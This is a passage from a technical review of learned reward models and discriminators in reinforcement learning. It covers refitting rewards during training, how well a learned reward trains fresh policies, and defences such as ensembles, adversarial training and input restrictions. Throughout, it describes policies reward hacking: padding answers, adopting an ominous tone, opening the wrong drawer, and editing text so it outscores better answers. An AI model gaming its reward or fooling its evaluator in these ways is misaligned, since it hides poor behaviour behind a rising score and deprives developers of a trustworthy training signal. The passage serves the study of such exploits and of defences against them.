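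A frozen discriminator might have given no protection here. If the starting policy cheated about as often as the demonstrations did, the best discriminator for that policy would output 0.5 for both honest and dishonest answers, and once frozen it would keep doing so however common cheating became. But the experiment compared training with and without a discriminator, not a refitted discriminator with a frozen one, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of refitting. The formula also can't fully explain the result. It predicts that cheating will settle near the demonstrations' 10%, because cheating earns more reward than honesty when the policy cheats less often than the demonstrations do.

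In the other two VARL tasks, the check was sound but incomplete. On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and its edits stayed close in size to human fixes, while a model trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the whole program. In story writing, where another language model's preference served as the check, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. A model trained on that preference alone won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

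The story experiments also show that refitting doesn't always cure a length exploit. When the discriminator was given full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. This is the same overshooting as in the three-action problem, repeated in alternating directions. Damani and colleagues made training steadier by giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. PARED kept length as a feature without such swings, perhaps because half the data in each refit was the same initial data, which limits how far the weights can move in one step.

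Wu and colleagues used a discriminator to correct a different exploit, in which a policy rewarded for chords that fit the melody learned to repeat a few simple ones. They added the discriminator's score for how much the chords resembled real music to the reward. In simulations, models trained without that score also played in harmony but with much less variety. Twelve experienced musicians who played with the system rated it higher than an earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. The earlier system also had different training data and no entropy bonus, so their ratings can't isolate the discriminator's effect.

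### Learning what counts as good reasoning

A discriminator that only learns who wrote an answer may learn the expert's style instead of what makes the answer good. PARED shows some of this problem. In a separate test, the discriminator distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from another model's answers with an AUC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, the AUC was 0.676. Much of the apparent difference between expert and policy was therefore probably a difference between two language models.

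R-AIRL changes the labels to avoid this. A policy solution counts as a positive example if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. The negative examples are policy solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with inserted errors. Both classes then contain text from the policy and text in the expert's style. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 31% of the problems when the labels recorded only who wrote the solution, and 56% when they took the final answer into account.

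With one score per solution, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine model-dataset combinations. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of the problems with R-AIRL and 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning. Training on the correct answers, which R-AIRL is meant not to need, reached 89.0%. Scoring every token was much less stable, and the same model solved only 38.4%. In some runs, the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, so refitting doesn't guarantee that the reward keeps tracking performance on the task.

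Two methods from late 2025 belong to the same family. According to Damani and colleagues, RARO trains a reasoning policy and a critic against each other without a task-specific verifier. Generative adversarial distillation uses a discriminator to transfer abilities from a proprietary model whose token probabilities are unavailable.

### Refitting a reward model on its own scores

Discriminators can be refit at every step because the demonstrations supply the correct labels. A preference reward model needs judgments of the policy's new answers, and collecting them from people at every step would be slow and expensive. Two methods from 2026 use the reward model itself to label the answers.

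*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model while the policy trains. At each step, the reward model scores several answers to a prompt and treats the highest-scoring one as preferred to the lowest. It also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that the policy computes for each answer. R2M keeps the added computation low by updating only the final scoring layer and the module that reads these states.

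With Llama 3 8B and GRPO, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a length-adjusted test of general helpfulness, from 29.5% to 35.6%. With a smaller model on a summarization task, it raised the win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%. The hidden states seem essential. When Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring layer on the reward model's own labels, the AlpacaEval result still improved to 32.0%, but the summarization result dropped to 67.0%, well below the result with a frozen reward.

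Because R2M uses the policy's hidden states, its reward is also hard to reuse with another policy, regardless of what it has learned about preferences. Different language models represent text differently, so a module trained on one model's hidden states would be of little use with another's.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposed value-anchored on-policy feedback, or SAVE, which needs only the text. It gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average reward of the current policy's answers to a prompt. SAVE treats answers that score clearly above this prediction as positive examples and those clearly below it as negative ones. It ignores answers close to the prediction, especially early in training. It then updates the reward model to push the two groups' scores further apart.

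SAVE raised a public 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. The gains were smaller when the policy did not train, which suggests that a changing policy supplies more useful examples. Changing the labeling method had a larger effect. Accuracy fell to about 69% when Wang and colleagues replaced the learned prediction with the plain average of each group's scores.

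### What is left when training ends

Like GAIL's discriminator, a refitted one may provide little signal once the policy has caught up with the expert. For PARED, Wiliński and colleagues show that if the policy's averages match the experts' on all 44 quantities, the best discriminator gives each quantity zero weight, so every answer gets the same reward, log 0.5. They list this fading signal among the method's limitations.

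A nearly constant reward can still harm a new policy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group, so small differences in reward produce updates about as large as big ones do. If the remaining differences are mostly noise, the policy trains on that noise, with only the KL penalty limiting how far it moves.

Old data can keep more in the reward. Suppose that, as in PARED, half of the policy data in each refit comes from the starting policy and half from the current one. The best unrestricted discriminator is then

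D = p_E / (p_E + ½p₀ + ½p_π)

where p₀ is the starting policy's probability of the behavior. In the three-action problem, once the policy has moved from its uniform start to the expert's 60/40 split between A and B, D is 0.56 for A, 0.52 for B and 0 for C. Without the old data, it would be 0.5 for both A and B and undetermined for C. The old data therefore does more than steady the training. It also preserves the early lesson that C is bad.

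This works only if the starting policy made the mistakes that a fresh policy will make. When a run begins from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the old data contains few mistakes of any kind. A replay buffer that holds only recent batches has a similar weakness. R-AIRL's buffer covers 50 batches of a 400-step run, so by the end it no longer contains the policy's early answers. R-AIRL's corrupted expert solutions partly compensate, because the discriminator has to keep rejecting them however good the policy becomes.

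The policy and the reward can also develop the same blind spots, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes as a common result when policies and evaluators adapt to each other. In PARED, this could happen with anything the eight features miss. If the policy learned to fool Gemma into rating its answers as helpful as the experts', the features would match and refitting would not reveal the difference.

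The risk is greater when the reward model supplies its own labels. If it overrates an answer, that answer becomes a positive example, and the next update raises the score of similar answers further. Live feedback in Atari could break this cycle because the labeler compared clips by the game score, not the learned reward. Demonstrations also give a discriminator some outside information, although they show only what the expert did, not whether new behavior is good or bad.

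### The missing test of the final reward

PARED compared a frozen reward with one refitted during training. The frozen reward was the first one, fitted to answers from the starting policy, and its failure shows that a reward can go out of date as its policy trains. The comparison didn't test retraining, which would mean freezing the final reward, after 1,250 steps of refitting, and training a fresh copy of the model on it.

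Either result is plausible. The final reward had learned not to favor very long answers, so it might avoid the exploit that made the first one fail. But it could barely separate the fine-tuned policy's answers from the experts', so it might contain too little information to train a new policy. The final reward might retain more information in a run that started from the original Qwen model, where the discriminators still had an AUC of 0.68 near the end. None of the discriminator experiments described above tested this by training a fresh language model on the final discriminator.

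R-AIRL offers partial evidence. It took rewards trained alongside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on three datasets, and used each to pick the best of 16 answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations of reward and task, by 1.9 to 13 percentage points, so the rewards clearly contained information that was useful beyond the policies they had trained with. However, selection is a much weaker test than training because it doesn't change the model generating the answers.

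Wang and colleagues came closest to the missing test when they trained a fresh policy on the reward model that SAVE had improved. The table compares that policy with the in-loop policy and with one trained by GRPO on the original reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Policy and benchmark | Original reward | SAVE, in-loop policy | SAVE, fresh policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 16.3% | 17.9% | 20.2% |
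| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 24.4% | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 59.8% | 62.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 30.2% | 33.5% | 33.9% |

The fresh policy did better than the in-loop policy on five of the six measures, though some of the differences are small. This shows that a reward that co-adapted with one language-model policy can still train another. The fresh policy may have benefited from having the improved reward from its first step. But the reward model had already learned from a large set of preference comparisons before SAVE began, and refitting changed its benchmark accuracy by only about one point. Most of what the fresh policy learned from it probably came from those earlier comparisons. A discriminator fitted only to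 demonstrations has not learned from such comparisons, so it could still fail the same test.

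## Testing and preparing a learned reward for reuse

A single fresh run, like the ones that tested SAVE's rewards, can show that a reward trains another policy. It can't show which other policies the reward would train, or how much optimization the reward can take before the true reward falls. A fuller retraining test has six steps:

1. Freeze the reward, together with anything else that affects its output, such as the constants that normalize its scores.
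2. Score the in-loop policy on both the frozen reward and the true reward. Its old training curve can't supply the first number, because the reward was changing at the time.
3. Train several fresh policies with different starting models, optimizers and random seeds. Include the model and algorithm that will use the reward in practice.
4. Where the true reward is available during training, train a control policy on it with the same optimizer and budget.
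5. Record both rewards at regular intervals, against training steps and against KL divergence from the starting policy.
6. Keep training past the planned length, because the true reward may start to fall only later.

It helps to repeat both the reward learning and the retraining, as McKinney and colleagues did with HalfCheetah. The spread in performance among policies trained on one reward shows a developer who plans to reuse it how reliably it works. Judging the method that produced the reward also requires comparing rewards from repeated runs of that method.

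Tests of a learned reward should use different kinds of optimizers. In the Arctic study, PPO agents usually reached port when trained on rewards that led a planner to take absurdly long routes, so testing with PPO alone would have missed the problem.

The same reward can look poor when judged by training steps and good when judged by KL divergence from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues tested a perfectly accurate reward with closely spaced scores. It raised the true reward slowly, but at any given true reward, the policy had moved less far from its starting point than it did under less accurate rewards. The comparison between rewards also depends on the length of the run. In the first few epochs, some imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself did, but their gains leveled off sooner.

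### Substitutes for the true reward, and the cost

Outside games and simulators, the test needs a substitute for the true reward. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as their gold reward model, and repeated the experiment with a different one to check that the results didn't depend on the choice. *RewardBench 2* used the average score on nine standard tests of a language model's abilities. A language model can also compare answers from two policies, preferably in both orders in case it favors the first one it sees. People can also judge a sample of the answers.

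The substitute should be as independent of the learned reward as possible. Two reward models with the same training data or base model may overrate the same answers, and a policy that exploits both will look successful. This worry is realistic because *RewardBench 2* found that reward models slightly favor text written by the model they were built from.

These tests take a lot of human labeling and computing. Three starting models, two optimizers and three seeds make 18 training runs. If people judge 100 answers at each of five checkpoints in every run, they make 9,000 judgments, more than the 6,800 labels used for each Atari reward. Razin and colleagues trained policies with about one billion parameters on two H100 GPUs and policies with about three billion on four.

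Running the *RewardBench 2* benchmark, by contrast, takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with eight billion parameters. It makes sense to discard bad rewards with quick checks first, but the rewards that pass still need to be tested with full retraining.

### Four possible results

The table compares a fresh policy with the in-loop policy, scoring both on the same frozen reward. Ordinary RLHF has no in-loop policy, so the starting model can take its place.

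| Learned reward of the fresh policy | True reward of the fresh policy | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The reward contains useful information that the in-loop policy had not fully used | Whether the true reward falls with more training or another optimizer |
| Higher | Lower | Exploitation | What the fresh policy's highest-scoring behavior looks like |
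| Lower | Lower | The reward gave too little guidance, or the optimizer failed | Whether the same optimizer can learn from the true reward |
| Lower | Higher | The reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order | Whether the in-loop policy was exploiting the reward |

A fresh policy that beats the in-loop policy on both rewards is a good sign, but only for the amount of training it has had so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' insulin-dosing policies looked fine at first and deteriorated later.

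When the fresh policy scores lower on both, it has failed to find higher-scoring behavior that the in-loop policy shows is possible. The control run helps to explain why. If the control also fails, the optimizer or the training budget is probably at fault. If it succeeds, the learned reward gives too little guidance from that starting point, but may still work for a policy that starts from a better one.

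In the last row, the fresh policy behaves better than the in-loop policy, but the frozen reward gives it a lower score. Further training may therefore move the fresh policy toward the worse behavior. This row's pattern could arise if the in-loop policy was exploiting the reward by the end of its own training, or if the fresh run stopped before its true reward peaked.

These interpretations apply only when the differences are clearly larger than the spread between seeds and both measurements are available. Without the learned reward's scores, McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah failures could belong in either the second row or the third.

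### Rewards that teach some policies and not others

A reward can give a policy too little guidance without being wrong about anything. Razin and colleagues explain this with reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward over the answers a policy gives to the same prompt. They proved that the training time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

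where the variance comes from the starting policy's answers. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and the policy's network. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

Because the variance depends on the policy's own answers, the same reward can be informative for one policy and nearly flat for another. Suppose each answer to a prompt is clumsy, fair or excellent. A weak policy gives clumsy and fair answers equally often, while a strong policy gives fair and excellent answers equally often. The table shows two made-up rewards.

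| | Clumsy | Fair | Excellent | Variance for the weak policy | Variance for the strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

Both rewards rank the answers perfectly. But if training only adjusts the odds between a policy's two kinds of answer, with no KL penalty, a reward gap of 0.1 between them takes ten times as many gradient steps as a gap of 1. So Reward 1 is much better for the weak policy, and Reward 2 is much better for the strong one. The general theorem guarantees a smaller slowdown, because a hundredfold drop in variance raises its lower bound on training time by a factor of only 4.6.

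A reward fitted mostly to comparisons between good answers may resemble Reward 2, which is one possible reason the HalfCheetah rewards failed to train new policies.

Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to test the effect of the starting policy. The table shows how much each reward model raised the gold reward of three roughly one-billion-parameter policies. Scores are comparable only within a row.

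| Starting policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.173 | 0.108 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.105 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best choice for one Llama policy and, narrowly, the worst for the other. The policies had the same architecture and size but different fine-tuning.

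A reward model with high variance can still be a poor one to optimize. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies, and its learned reward rose the most. But it ranked only 64–68% of the policies' answer pairs correctly, compared with 70–76% for the other reward models, so its effect on the gold reward ranked last or near last for each policy.

Rescaling the reward helps only partly. Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale before training, and the differences remained. When they switched to GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of answers, the four reward models did about equally well for the fine-tuned Llama policy, but the best reward model still differed between the other two policies.

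Developers can measure a learned reward's variance and accuracy on a new policy's answers before training that policy. Razin and colleagues used ten answers to each of 500 prompts. These measurements take little compute and can help predict the result in the third row of the earlier table, but they only describe the start of training.

### When the reward model and policy don't match

*RewardBench 2* trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO on 17 reward models. The policy's average score on the nine tests was 54.1 before training. The table leaves out three deliberately bad reward models. Its best-of-16 scores come from a somewhat different set of tests, so they can't be compared with the scores after PPO.

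| Reward models | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from the Tulu family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from the Tulu family, with different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The mismatched reward models were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at picking answers, but the worst for training. Testing only how well they pick answers would have led to choosing the wrong ones for training.

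The mismatch was also surprisingly small, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training. With the same preference data and settings, the policy scored 60.4 when trained with a reward model built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, but 54.5 and 55.8 with two built from Llama Instruct.

The scores don't show whether the mismatched runs failed because the policy exploited the reward or because the reward gave it too little guidance. Each score also comes from the run's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline. The researchers advise developers to train their own reward model using a good model's recipe, instead of reusing the finished model. If that advice always held, preparing a reward for reuse across models would have little point.

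Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to tell policies apart. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers from one language model and one from another, with the models drawn from a varied pool. The reward model learns to score the pair from the same model higher than a mixed pair. Fine-tuning on human rankings then teaches it which differences people care about. During RL, the reward model scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt.

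They used frozen reward models to train four policies with PPO. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before RL | InternLM2-Reward-7B | Skywork-Reward-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

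Dou and colleagues built POLAR-7B from an InternLM model, and it improved four policies from three model families. The Skywork and WorldPM reward models also improved all four, though by less. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy therefore doesn't always prevent reuse, even for conventional reward models.

Some of POLAR's advantage comes from the reference answers. The InternLM policy scored 59.7 when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that had neither references nor the special pre-training. Adding references raised the score to 60.8, and adding the pre-training raised it to 63.2. The references alone weren't enough, since the policy scored only 56.4 when fine-tuned directly on them. These results are for a policy from the same family as the reward model, so they don't show which component makes POLAR work for Llama and Qwen.

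Needing a reference answer for every prompt also limits reuse. A new policy can train only on prompts that already have a good answer, and it may lose reward when its answers are better than the references but different from them.

### Failures that rising success can hide

Retraining can go wrong even when the true reward rises. *CriticHack*, from October 2026, tests frozen reward models that score a robot's behavior from camera images and a written instruction. In one task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of several. The researchers trained a policy on Robometer, one of these models, and used the simulator's records to count how often the robot opened the middle drawer and how often it failed by opening a different one.

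Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the noise. On a physical robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy.

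Robometer also looked accurate by the usual measure, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognize. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective explains why both outcomes became more common. While optimization is weak, an outcome's share grows if its average learned reward is above the average for all outcomes. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt received its group's average reward, a β of 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%.

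This rule gives a check that needs no training. A developer runs the starting policy, labels its failures by type, and looks for types that score above the behavior they compete with. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its prediction was right in all nine of the researchers' studies. The researchers made seven of these predictions before training.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy. The check flagged one of three cube arrangements, and training in that arrangement raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, wrong-cube stacks disappeared. One of those two only swapped the positions of the target and the decoy. A reward can therefore pass one retraining test and fail the next after a very small change to the task.

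The check can evaluate only the types of failure that the developer thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. The rule also describes only weak optimization. Under stronger optimization in a restricted version of the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell, as in ordinary overoptimization.

### Fitting the reward to more policies

A fresh policy may behave in ways that the in-loop policy never tried or abandoned early, so an obvious precaution is to fit the reward to more kinds of behavior.

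Razin and colleagues' data show the danger of fitting a reward model to only one policy's answers. They fitted five reward models, each to a different mixture of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons between answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table gives three of the mixtures.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
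|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model fitted only to the policy's answers was much less accurate on answers from other sources. Using outside answers for a quarter of the prompts removed most of this drop in accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on the policy's own answers. The pattern was the same with a smaller policy. Razin and colleagues didn't train other policies on these reward models, so the result doesn't show how well they would work for retraining.

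The evidence for including bad behavior is weaker, because McKinney and colleagues suspected but did not confirm that a lack of it spoiled their HalfCheetah rewards. Keeping early comparisons when refitting a reward still seems worthwhile, because they require no extra labeling. Collecting new comparisons of bad behavior is a harder choice, since each one uses a label that could have been used to compare a good answer with a slightly better one.

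For rewards learned from demonstrations, the counterpart is to collect demonstrations in environments with different dynamics, which also reveals parts of the reward that a single environment leaves undetermined.

### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble helps with errors that differ between reward models. In the earlier example, the starting model gives a rare bad answer with probability 0.001, and every other answer scores 0. Suppose five reward models score the bad answer 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 and agree on everything else. With β = 1, training on the first reward model alone would raise the bad answer's probability to 89%. Averaging the five gives a score of 5 and a probability of 12.9%. A pessimistic rule that uses the lowest score gives a score of 1 and a probability of 0.3%.

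If all five networks gave the bad answer a score of 5, neither rule would help. Networks with the same base model and training data are likely to share some errors, such as a preference for long answers.

The most direct evidence for ensembles from retraining comes from McKinney and colleagues' gridworld, where averaging five networks eliminated the failures. For language models, *CriticHack* cites a 2024 paper by Coste and colleagues, which reports that ensembles of reward models help reduce overoptimization. That result concerns how far one policy can train, and it doesn't show that an ensemble fitted alongside one policy will work for another.

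Another form of pessimism lowers the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, this penalty prevented the decline in best-of-n selection. But Tien and colleagues' robots did worse with a similar penalty, because the frozen network that measured unfamiliarity could itself be exploited.

Pessimism may especially hinder a fresh policy. If a new model writes in a different style from the one that supplied the data, many of its good answers will look unfamiliar, and a strong penalty will give them all low scores. This makes the reward harder to exploit but also harder to learn from. Averaging may instead make learning easier, as Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models makes the reward less likely to be flat for a given policy.

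### Adversarial training

Developers can also look for errors in a reward model before training a policy on it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models with an automated search that edits a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. They then trained reward models not to raise an answer's score when someone misspells words, swaps tokens or inserts an irrelevant sentence. They also trained reward models to rank answers correctly despite small disturbances to the models' internal representation of the text.

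The attacks still often worked after adversarial training. Simple edits to characters and words succeeded 93% of the time against the original reward model and 63% against the retrained one. Replacing words with others that fit the context succeeded 99% of the time before the training and 97% after, although the average number of edits rose from 49 to 83. Inserted sentences raised an answer's score in 2.3% of cases before the training and almost never after.

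In RLHF, the more relevant test, policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, these policies won about 46% of comparisons against policies trained on the original reward model and lost 39–43%, with the rest tied. The improvement is small but statistically significant.

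The reward model given stronger adversarial training predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the original, but policies trained with it were about as good as those trained with the medium-strength version. Prediction accuracy again did not indicate how useful a reward model would be for training.

Tamber and colleagues always paired a policy with a reward model built from the same Llama model, so they didn't test whether this training makes a reward work for other models. Their edits also differ from many of the exploits in earlier experiments, which were fluent answers that were too long or only partly met the judge's criteria. Tamber and colleagues describe another method, Adv-RM, which trains a policy to write bad answers that score highly, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. Adv-RM is closer to using a retraining test as a source of data, and it should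 find exploits that a fresh policy could plausibly reach.

### Restricting what the reward can use

A reward can't give higher scores for a feature that isn't among its inputs. For example, removing answer length from PARED's features worked about as well as refitting the reward throughout training.

*CriticHack* shows how to restrict the input when no single feature is to blame. After each simulated attempt, it moves every object the instruction didn't mention back to its original position, re-renders the images, and gives them to the same Robometer model, so a robot that opened the wrong drawer appears to have opened nothing.

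On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points with this reward, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

A cruder restriction, which gave no reward whenever the robot moved an unnamed object, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers. Designing a good restriction therefore requires knowing what the task allows. The re-rendering also requires a simulator during training, although the resulting policies kept their advantage on the physical robot.

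Deciding which inputs a language reward model should ignore is much harder. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of good and reward-hacking answers to find internal features associated with the hacks, then edits the model's final scoring layer to ignore them, without further training. This made eight reward models more robust on a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs while preserving their general ability. The edit can cover only kinds of hacking for which examples have been collected, and a fresh policy may find others.

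Some misleading inputs are also necessary, as the distance to the patient's mouth was for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot.

### Setting a limit on optimization

If errors remain, a developer can limit how far the fresh policy moves. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests how slowly the useful KL budget grows with the amount of data, but the developer has to find the budget's actual size by continuing a retraining run until the true reward falls.

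A limit measured this way applies only to the model and optimizer in that run, because another model may start out much more likely to exploit the same error. A KL limit also can't help when the reward favors a failure from the first step. In the *CriticHack* experiments, wrong-drawer failures under Robometer grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so stopping earlier would have produced fewer of them but also less improvement on the task.
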